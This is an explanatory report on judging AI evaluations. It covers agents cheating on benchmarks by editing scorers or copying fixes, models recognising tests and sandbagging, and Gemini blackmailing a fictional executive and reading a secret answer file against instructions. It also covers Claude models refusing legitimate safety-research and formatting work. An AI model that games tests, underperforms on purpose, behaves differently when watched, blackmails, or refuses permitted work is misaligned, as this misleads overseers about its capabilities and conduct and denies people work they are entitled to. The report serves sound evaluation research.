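Some agents pass a test without doing the task as intended. NIST, the American standards agency, gave several examples in late 2025. METR saw models change the code that scored their work. The company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online, and when it blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%. On SWE-bench Verified, agents searched the project's version history and found information about later changes to the code.

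NIST defines cheating by the evaluator's intent. If a solution defeats the purpose of the task, it counts as cheating, even if no instruction forbade it and the model couldn't have known it was wrong. This rule suits decisions about what a test measures, though it would be a harsh way to judge a person's honesty. A score that comes from reading the answer key doesn't predict how the model will do on work that has no answer key, whatever the model understood about the rules. Counting such scores also puts models that solve the tasks as intended at a disadvantage.

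The definition requires evaluators to know what they intended. If the claim is that an agent can fix new bugs, a fix copied from the project's history is no evidence for it, because the history doesn't yet contain a new bug's fix. An evaluator might still see nothing wrong with searching the history, since programmers look things up all the time.

To detect cheating, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that a model could pass only by cheating. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in most cases and that more capable models generally cheated more often. These rates were measured on impossible tasks, and a model may cheat less when it can solve the task properly.

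Another approach is to remove the opportunity to cheat and rerun the test. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, did this on SWE-bench Pro with Claude Opus 4.8, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026). In 63% of its successes, the model had found the fix in the version history or on the web. When Cursor closed off both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That is a drop of 14 points, although copied fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the first score. If the other successes stayed the same, Opus 4.8 solved roughly three quarters of the tasks it had previously looked up. So a model that cheats on a task may well be able to do it honestly, but only a rerun can show this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark because models copied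 fixes.

If a rerun isn't possible, the evaluator has to decide how to count the attempts in which the model cheated, which can affect the result more than anything else in the test. METR estimates time horizons much as AISI does, but for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time instead of 80%. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how cheating is counted.

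Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 30%, and the model's 50% horizon is shorter than these tasks. If the evaluator leaves out the four attempts that involved cheating, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the horizon equals the length of the tasks. If the evaluator counts cheating as success, the rate is 70%, and the horizon is longer than the tasks.

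Counting cheating as failure is right for a claim about what the model has shown it can do legitimately, but the estimate will be too low if the model would have solved some of those tasks anyway. Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful because a model may be more inclined to cheat when it is stuck. Counting them as successes makes sense only if the same trick would work outside the test. METR also regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures would be rough even if the model had never cheated. A report that gives only "over 270 hours" or only "11.3 hours" omits the most important fact about the test, which is that the estimate depends on how cheating is scored.

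### When human and model graders disagree

Testers increasingly leave it to a model to decide whether an attempt was a cheat, a refusal or an honest failure. In a rare measurement of how far people and models agree, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro had engineers and AI agents review the same 286 tasks. For the types of fault that the agents' review reported, the engineers' judgements overlapped in 74% of cases. They differed most over lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark) and the agents' review in about 30 (4.1%). If the engineers were right, an audit by agents alone would have left in more than half of the tasks whose lenient tests make scores too high.

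The engineers formed their own opinion of each task before looking at the agents' analysis. This order matters because people who see a model's verdict first may simply accept it. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe a trial by government institutes from several countries. Two models judged how safely AI agents had handled tasks involving fraud and private information in nine languages. Human annotators then labelled the same attempts and could consult the models' verdicts. The researchers define the discrepancy rate as the share of tasks on which a person and a judge model disagree about pass or fail.

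This rate can understate disagreement in other ways. If the person labels an agent's harmful task as partly completed and the judge labels it as fully completed, they count as agreeing, because both labels mean "fail". The rate also leaves out attempts that the annotators couldn't assess, which are likely to be hard for a model to assess too.

Even an accurate discrepancy rate doesn't show how much the errors change the result. A tester also needs to know whether the judge is too strict or too lenient, as with the graders of harmful answers discussed earlier.

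In a test of a claim that a model "will not" do something, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real cases even if its error rate is low. If 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful, a judge that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies will flag about 109 in all, so about 92% of its apparent wedge cases will be mistakes. Counting every flagged reply as a lapse would give a lapse rate about eleven times the true one. A person can check the 109 flagged replies in an afternoon, but finding the harmful reply that the judge missed is much harder because it is among the other 9,891.

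## Whether the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere

Even a sound test can mislead if the model behaves differently in it than it normally would. Evaluators may wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability because it didn't use it in the test, or that it won't misbehave because it behaved unusually well there. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls testing whether models will misbehave a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what they can do.

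### Refusal, denial, sandbagging and recognition

The simplest cause is refusal. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated scenario in which OpenAI's o3 worked as a cybersecurity assistant. The user wanted o3 to review a document, check out a branch of code and set up access controls, but o3 kept replying, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A grader that checked only for finished work would have given o3 no credit for security skills, even though o3 never tried the tasks. These refusals came from the model itself, unlike the blocked prompts in the Fable 5 tests.

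A judge model found clearly needless refusals in about 4% of o3's conversations and in less than 1% of Claude Sonnet 4's. These rates come from extreme scenarios, so they don't measure how often either model refuses ordinary users. The harness, which Anthropic built for Claude, also caused o3 to make clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. Evaluators have to separate such errors from refusals.

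A model may also deny an ability it has. In *Won't vs. Can't*, a 2025 note from Anthropic, a researcher asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether it was "physically" able to draw various things with text characters, leaving morality aside. It said it could draw a cat, a mango and a person skiing, but when asked about a bomb, death and tear gas, it claimed it couldn't draw anything with text characters. About three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects produced this split, and none produced the reverse. A lack of skill can't explain the pattern, because the model denied the general ability it had just shown with the cat.

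The note's second example is weaker. Claude 3.5 Haiku listed "top" GitHub projects about delicious fish but said it couldn't search GitHub for rotten fish. It had no internet access, so the denial was the more accurate reply here.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to establish because it requires evidence about why the model did badly. In Anthropic's example, a researcher had spent hours watching new copies of an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate a computer, browsing Wikipedia and editing spreadsheets. The researcher then asked a fresh copy to find photos of them online, and it replied that it had no internet access. When asked what would happen if it clicked on Firefox, it offered to show the researcher, but clicked on the text editor next to Firefox. Other copies had clicked the right icon every time or almost every time.

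The missed click looks deliberate, but it happened only once. Suppose an honest copy misses the icon once in 50 attempts and a copy that is avoiding the task misses it half the time. The miss then multiplies the odds of avoidance by 25. That figure is too high if the researcher would have overlooked the same slip during a dull task. A better test would repeat the request many times, mixed with harmless requests that need the same icon, and compare how often the model misses in each case. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models show that a model can be trained to underperform on cue, but Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often Claude does so without such training.

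The remaining cause is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misconduct, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a scenario in which correct answers would have an unwelcome consequence. The model wrote in its reasoning, "This seems like a test of ethical behavior". If it then answers correctly, a tester can't tell whether it would have done so without recognising the test.

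Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes an experiment to check whether it does. When his team removed a model's recognition of a test from its reasoning, the model acted covertly more often.

A tester can avoid most denials by giving the model the task instead of asking whether it can do it. Helpful-only versions and fine-tuning may overcome refusals and sandbagging, but they don't necessarily remove evaluation awareness. Anthropic warns that even models not trained to refuse often behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated.

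### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The most direct way to find out whether a model can tell tests from real use is to ask it. According to The Decoder, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, and asked them which were which. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, repeated part of this with 37 open models. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

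Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests that it may be, so its answer doesn't show whether it would have noticed a test while working. A model may also recognize only the format of benchmarks. Nayan and colleagues therefore used prompts in which some real requests were formatted like a benchmark and some test questions were phrased casually. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing, because it labelled nearly everything in benchmark format as a test.

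Testers can instead search the model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Fortune (2025) reports that such remarks appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This method misses anything the model recognises but doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 was less aware of being tested.

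A third method compares behavior in matched scenarios, where the request stays the same and only the signs of a test change. It measures what evaluators care about most, but it doesn't show why the behavior changed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. If believing they were being tested had made the models more cautious, calling the situation real should not have had the same effect. Perhaps both introductions made the request seem more serious. A cruder, keyword-based scoring method gave rates between 17% and 18% for all three versions, so it would not have detected the change.

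Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7. This doesn't prove that the probes detect whether a model recognises a test, because a prompt can come from a test without the model recognising it as one.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training a Qwen model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions and 14.8% of answers to ordinary users' messages. It almost disappeared when the instructions stated that this was not an evaluation. The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's earlier internal activity. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC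 of only 0.661 across four datasets, and two other kinds of tool were also unreliable.

The symbol is an imperfect standard, though. In scenarios where an AI agent might blackmail someone, it appeared in only 0.4% of answers, even when the instructions stated that the model was being evaluated. The symbol seems mainly to indicate that a question is exam-style, so the experiment provides little evidence about awareness in long tasks with tools.

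Altering a model's internal activity may provide evidence about what causes its behavior. If a model behaves worse once researchers suppress its recognition of tests, that recognition may have been restraining it. But the same intervention can also affect behavior directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the units in the QwQ-32B model whose activity changed most when it wrote about being in a test. When they held 5,000 of these units at their usual level, the model almost stopped writing about being in a test and refused fewer harmful requests.

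Refusals also fell in runs that had never contained a remark about tests. The missing remarks explained only 4–10% of the fall. About half came from the units' direct contribution to refusal. Feng and colleagues tested this by preserving that part of the units' output. A tester who saw only the fall in refusals would have greatly overestimated the effect of the remarks.

### Better conduct, worse conduct or little change

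Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, provide some of the clearest evidence that models become more cautious. They translated 199 harmful requests from English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, and added 200 benign requests in all six languages. Four open models answered every request under five conditions, which produced 47,880 responses. In the baseline condition, the prompt began "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other four added a note in the language of the request:

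| Content of the note | Change in refusal of harmful requests | Change in refusal of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs responses to improve its service | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| An AI safety team reviews the logged responses | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| A machine-style tag marks the conversation as a safety test | +9.0 points | +3.0 points |
| The conversation is a formal, scored safety test | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |

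The plain statement about a test raised refusal of harmful requests for every model in every language, by an average of 14.4 points in the Indic languages and 10.6 in English. It also made the models less useful, raising refusal of benign Indic requests from 6.9% to 11.3%. A developer that tested its model only with an obvious test prompt would therefore overestimate how often the model refuses both harmful and harmless requests.

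The comparison between the first two notes is useful because both mention logging and neither contains the word "test". Mentioning the safety team raised refusals by 4.6 points. That could still be a response to the threat of enforcement rather than to signs of a test, since a company may review real users' messages too. All the notes also stated the model's situation, which a model usually has to infer in a real evaluation. The study covers models with up to 72 billion parameters and with reasoning turned off, so the effect sizes may not carry over to the leading systems. The grader's labels were also less reliable in Telugu, where they often differed from a native speaker's.

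Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a model can also behave worse when it recognises that a scenario is artificial. The team ran Gemini in three settings. The first had 40 office-style tasks that conflicted with ethical rules, such as completing patient records before an audit when some of the data were missing. The team ran two versions of each task five times each, for a total of 400 runs. In the second setting, which was run 100 times, an AI agent about to be wiped discovered that the executive responsible was having an affair. The third, run 60 times, involved guessing a secret number.

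A judge model read Gemini's full reasoning and rated how clearly Gemini treated the scenario as something other than what it was presented as. In runs with clear signs of this, Gemini acted unethically almost as often as it did overall. But it misbehaved less than usual when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more when it described a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. In one run, it reasoned that the "solution" to the puzzle was "undeniably blackmailing Kyle", the executive. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably avoided unethical actions in all three settings.

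This is compatible with Garg and colleagues' result, because their strongest note named a safety test and ruled out Gemini's other interpretations. It also means that misconduct in a test doesn't give a lower bound on misconduct elsewhere, the way a success does for an ability. A model that blackmails a character in what it treats as a game might never blackmail a real person.

The team doesn't claim to have shown that the puzzle interpretation causes the misconduct. Gemini might be more inclined both to see puzzles and to break rules. In some runs, it also recognised an ethics test and falsified data anyway. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes another explanation, that models sometimes misbehave in tests because they are trying to please the researchers.

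Gemini's cheating in the number game is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. Gemini had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and each "higher" or "lower" hint had a 30% chance of being wrong. Each hint carries at most about 0.12 bits of information, so 15 hints provide less than 2 of the 10 bits needed, and an honest player will usually fail. The prompt described the game as a measure of reasoning ability and told the model not to cheat, so correctly recognizing it as a test gave Gemini no permission to cheat. Gemini still often read the answer from a file or found another way around the rules, even in a version that allowed it to give up.

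Other researchers have found little effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who added remarks about tests to the reasoning of open models or removed them, and saw at most small changes in the answers. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an attempt to suppress test awareness in a Llama-based model hardly changed the model's measured tendency towards self-preservation. But increasing awareness lowered the measure from 56.7% to 39.9%.

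That difference makes sense if the model rarely recognised the test, because there would have been little awareness to suppress. Words associated with awareness appeared in only 0.8% of its responses before the intervention. The intervention could also have caused the fall from 56.7% by changing the model's conduct directly, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment. The result suggests that awareness didn't distort this measurement much, but awareness could still make a difference in a model that recognises tests more often.

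### AISI's search for sabotage

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The tasks included producing training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios, the model to be trained was the one under test, which gave it an apparent reason to do the work badly.

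Another model played the user and made up the tool results. To make these results more convincing, the researchers copied Claude Code's tools and usual behaviour. They then had a model summarise tasks from records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, and reran those tasks in the simulation. When models compared a real transcript with a simulated one, the best model identified the simulation 62% of the time and most did worse than chance, so the simulated setting looked fairly realistic.

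Models could still recognise the sabotage tasks as tests, and often pointed out that the stakes were much higher than in the real transcripts. Better software can't fully fix this, because the behaviour being tested may arise only when the stakes are high. But if the same kind of task also makes models suspicious in real use, their behaviour in the test may still be representative.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. A grader model flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked a sample and found only false alarms. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

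Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also frequently refused the work, especially when it would reduce a model's autonomy. An open refusal isn't sabotage, but it doesn't show how the model would have done the work, so the evidence against sabotage comes mainly from the runs in which the model took part. The refusals are wedge cases against the claim that these models will reliably help with safety research.

Sonnet 4.5 also refused requests outside the simulation. It once refused to format text for AISI staff because the text described scenarios involving deception. In another case, it refused to edit transcripts for an experiment on evaluation awareness until a researcher explained why the work mattered. Two anecdotes are too few to estimate a rate, but they make it unlikely that an artificial setting caused all the refusals.

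### Wording a "will not" claim

AISI calls its result initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage. It acknowledges that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of escaping detection. A good "will not" claim is equally cautious, and it specifies the behaviour, the setting, the number of runs and the highest rate of that behaviour consistent with the results.

If a model misbehaves in none of n independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour under those conditions could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, this upper limit is 0.3%. Suppose the model recognised 800 of those runs as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 200 are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, so the limit rises to 1.5%. Counting the runs in which the model's reasoning mentions being tested will usually underestimate how many to set aside. To support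 a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 clean, informative runs.

An evaluator might therefore write: "In 1,000 simulated tasks with access to company email, the model never attempted blackmail. It mentioned a possible test in 170. If it did not silently recognise the other 830 as tests, its rate of attempted blackmail in similar tasks is probably below about 0.4%." This is longer than "the model will not blackmail people", but a reader can see which situations it covers. The claim needs to be just as specific about the behaviour. Anthropic reported substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios, yet agents in other simulated settings still altered records or hid a code change. Those cases contradict the claim that a model "will not act against its users", but are consistent with the narrower claim that it "will not blackmail".

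Whether a contrary case refutes a claim about a model depends on the setting the claim names. Gemini's blackmail refutes the claim that it "will not blackmail in any scenario". To test the claim that it "will not blackmail in ordinary office work", a tester should remove the contrived details, keep the conflict and see whether the blackmail persists. DeepMind's team warns that a model that easily slips into treating a task as a puzzle may also do so in real work that resembles one. Blackmail in real use would refute a claim about real use, even if the model described the situation as a game in its reasoning.

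A single lapse may not refute a claim about how often a model misbehaves. If the model misbehaves on average once in 10,000 requests, there is about a 10% chance of finding at least one lapse in 1,000 independent requests, so a single lapse is mainly a reason to check more requests. At that rate, three or more lapses would occur in only about one in 6,500 samples of that size, so an evaluator who finds that many should withdraw the claim.

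## How a case is weighed, recorded and settled

A developer may report that a model never misbehaved in a test, and a critic may reply with a transcript in which it did. To judge how much either result shows, readers need facts that the score and the transcript don't include, such as how many independent attempts the tester made and how the tester chose what to report.

### What a clean test rules out

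If a model misbehaves at rate p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit used earlier for "will not" claims is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 520 clean runs, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

Medical researchers have used this "rule of three" since the 1970s for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough such a trial's methods for detecting side effects were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule addresses only the second question. A trial that never checked for liver damage can't put an upper limit on its rate, however many patients took part. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety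 signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has seen look more frequent than it is. After ten clean runs of a model, the limit is as high as 26% only because ten runs are very few, so it isn't evidence that the model misbehaves a quarter of the time.

The runs must also be independent, and prompts in a benchmark often aren't, because many are variants of the same template. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

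Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example of an unclear count. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 states that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were bad. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five bad responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Users would want to know this rate because they receive individual responses. Kaur looked at nine such reports from leading developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

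A clean test also covers only requests like those in it. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the harmful prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most real users aren't attackers, so the prompts might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

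### A clean test against one failure

Kaur's preprint is the work of one author at the laboratory of a security company, and it claims no new mathematics. Its main calculation is easy to check, and the figures are correct. Suppose a developer claims to have halved the rate of harmful answers, and an evaluator wants to know whether the rate is still p or has really fallen to p/2. A clean test of n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

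[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

One harmful answer among the n prompts multiplies them by

2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^(n − 1).

The 2 is there because any given prompt is twice as likely to produce harm at the higher rate. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, one of the two sets Kaur compared with user queries, the results are:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Effect of a clean test on the odds of the higher rate | Effect of one harmful answer |
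|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | × 0.07 | × 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | × 0.27 | × 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | × 0.77 | × 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | × 0.97 | × 1.95 |

In the third row, an evaluator who starts with even odds would think the higher rate 44% likely after a clean test and 61% likely after one harmful answer, so neither result should change anyone's mind much. A clean test provides almost no evidence at 0.01%, but at 1% it is strong evidence that the developer is right. Kaur uses the 1% case to reply to people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether.

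The two results carry equal evidence when the higher rate is about 0.133%. At that rate, a clean test divides the odds of the higher rate by 1.41 and one harmful answer multiplies them by 1.41. Kaur describes the clean test as the stronger evidence at any rate above that, and calculates that at 1% it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. This is correct, but the two results favour different rates only below 0.267%. Above 0.267%, one harmful answer in 520 also favours the lower rate, as Kaur notes. For example, an evaluator would expect about five harmful answers at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so seeing only one favours 0.5%.

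The calculation also assumes that both rates being compared are above zero. If the claim is that the model cannot produce the harmful answer at all, one genuine example refutes it, and the only doubt is whether the example is genuine. If the whole procedure, including the grader, would produce a false example 5% of the time from a model without the ability, a reproduced example multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by up to 20. This 20 and the 0.77 above concern different questions, so comparing them does not show that failures always outweigh clean tests. Kaur explicitly warns against that comparison.

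The number of clean prompts a test needs depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the starting odds are even, the test must divide the odds of the higher rate by at least 100. That takes 915 clean prompts to distinguish 1% from 0.5%, but 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. Kaur concludes that for very rare harms, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

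### Campaigns and positive controls

Skilled testers usually adapt each prompt to the model's last reply, and may send perhaps a hundred prompts this way. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because each prompt depends on the earlier replies. If the tester starts with a mistaken idea of the model's weakness, all hundred prompts may fail for the same reason. Applying the rule of three to the prompts as if they were separate trials would give an upper limit of 3%, which the campaign does not support. To get a second trial, another tester has to start again without seeing the first one's work.

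One campaign can still provide more evidence than a large benchmark. Let q₁ be the chance that it succeeds against a model with the dangerous behaviour, and q₀ the chance that it appears to succeed against an acceptable model. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, that factor is 0.11. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence in the comparison between 0.1% and 0.05%. But if q₀ is 85%, because the campaign gets something that looks harmful out of nearly any model, the factor is only 0.67. Five failed campaigns with q₀ at 85% provide less evidence than one with q₀ at 10%. These values are illustrative, and Kaur doesn't estimate them for any real method.

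To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. If their campaign succeeds against it nine times out of ten, a failure against a new model is informative. If it succeeds only twice out of ten, a failure divides the odds by 1.25 at best, which is very weak evidence. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed against them.

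A control that doesn't hide its behaviour overestimates q₁ for a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them. Password-locked models, like those Greenblatt and colleagues trained, would be a harder and more useful control because they have an ability they don't show by default. q₀ is more difficult to measure because testers must first establish that a model is acceptable. If they can't, they can use the highest plausible value of q₀, which gives a cautious estimate of the failed campaign's value as evidence.

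### What a selected success is worth

A success should also be reported with the number of attempts. By the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. But a single success in 100 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the chance that the next person succeeds within 100 attempts could be as low as 2.5% or above 99%. Such a transcript may refute a claim that the model never succeeds, but it is weak evidence of how much an attacker would gain.

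An average success rate can't be put into the formula either. A model that always fulfils two of ten harmful requests and never fulfils the other eight has an average rate of 20%, and so does a model that fulfils each of the ten a fifth of the time. After 49 attempts at each request, the first model will still have fulfilled only two, while the second will have fulfilled nearly all ten at least once. In Chouldechova and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment, the average stayed steady at higher temperatures, but more requests moved from practically no chance of success to a small one, so the share that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose. Testers should therefore publish the number of successes for each item as well as the overall average.

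Ten independent guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time. A longer test helps less than one might expect. If a prompt makes the model guess on 20 such questions, the model gets five right on average and has only a 1.4% chance of getting at least ten. But if a tester tries 50 such prompts, the best score reaches ten about half the time, and the tester could then report that a better prompt had doubled the score.

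Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it can occur without any training. The model stays the same, but the prompt with the highest score is likely to have been lucky on those particular items. The remedy is to test the chosen prompt on held-out items, where the guessing prompt's score would fall to about five out of 20. Prompts that differ only slightly tend to get the same questions right, so 50 near-copies inflate the score less than 50 independent ones.

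*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect in systems where a model rewrites its own prompt and keeps the best version. The experiments used 8 to 256 items to choose between rewrites, then held-out items from a set of 600 to check the gains. The winning rewrite's measured advantage exceeded its real one by about the amount expected from random noise. This suggests testers can estimate the inflation in advance, although using held-out items is still the safer way to remove it.

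*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate remedy called SIREN. The tester finishes the prompt search, freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a fresh set of items. SIREN repeatedly splits these items in two, uses one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results. In tests with eleven open models, SIREN changed some conclusions about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

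But in the main experiments, the weights were nearly equal. The formula used there gives prompts that score 60% and 70% weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. The result is therefore close to the average quality of the shortlist, while a wedge case usually depends on one prompt. For a wedge case, testing one prompt, chosen beforehand, on one untouched set of items is simpler and more relevant.

Selection matters much less when luck can't produce a success. If one prompt in fifty gets a model to write an exploit that really works, the 49 failures don't make it a fluke. They do suggest how hard it would be for someone else to find the prompt. More attempts also give the grader more chances to mistake a failure for a success, so somebody should check the apparent success by hand.

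The same problem affects claims that one model has beaten another. The top model on a leaderboard has usually had some luck as well as ability, and *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much that luck adds to its score. On a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 models and 500 tasks, two models shared the lead at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again each time. They measured how far each new winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on all 500 tasks, and scaled the result to the size of the full test. They estimate that the leading score is 0.9 points too high.

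That is a small correction, but the top scores are close. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. In the redrawn rankings, the top three models came first 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the time. A new record by half a point is therefore poor evidence against a claim that the old leader is better.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by choosing the leader on half of each benchmark's tasks and measuring it on the other half. Their correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction deals only with luck in the choice of tasks, and wouldn't detect the broken or memorised tasks that audits of this benchmark found.

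### What a record has to contain

Readers can make these calculations only if whoever reports a case has kept the necessary information. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often don't make clear in published work how they computed a success rate, and that their code frequently omits the calculation. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

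Settings that look trivial can change a test's result substantially. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack against the same Llama model with several reasonable setups. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with Meta's recommended template for marking where each message begins and ends, 85% with the default template in a popular software library, and 71% with a compressed copy of the model. When they left out the system message, the general instructions that come before a conversation, it succeeded on only 47%. Two honest testers could therefore report very different results for what they both call the same model.

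*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) asks researchers to report the exact model version, prompt, temperature, other sampling settings and software. If they use a model through a company's interface, they should also report the date of access, because the company can change the system behind the interface without changing the model's name. Anthropic, for example, can change the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 in this way.

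*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering research, also covers the number of runs, the budget and the stopping rule. A tester who keeps going until something works will always end with a success. If the record shows that the tester stopped at the first success, on attempt 69, readers can see that this is typical of a 1% success rate.

A record of a wedge case should also quote the disputed claim exactly, since a paraphrase can be easier to refute than the original. It should list every attempt, including those made while looking for a prompt, and link to the transcripts. In the invented example below, the developer of a model called Tern 2 has tested it on staff rotas and published a "cannot" claim, which a critic disputes.

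| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, quoted | "Tern 2 cannot plan a weekly rota for more than ten staff." |
| Reading of the claim | C: any plain request that contains no part of a finished rota. t: a valid rota in 50% of attempts. The critic fixed both before the held-out test. |
| Model and access | Tern 2, version of 3 March, through the developer's programming interface, 9–11 June |
| Original condition | The rules for the rota, then "Reply with the finished rota only." Full text attached. |
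| New condition | The same rules, then "First list who is available for each shift, then write the rota." Full text attached. |
| Settings and harness | Temperature 0.7, no system message, no tools, one request per attempt |
| Budget | 8,000 tokens per attempt. Two attempts in the new condition reached the limit and count as failures. |
| Search | 12 prompts on 20 practice rotas each, 240 attempts in all. The best prompt solved 15 of 20 and the worst solved 1. |
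| Held-out result | 60 fresh rotas, one attempt each. New condition: 41 valid (68%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 79%). Original condition: 3 valid (5%). |
| Grading rule | A program checks every rule, and one breach makes the rota invalid. |
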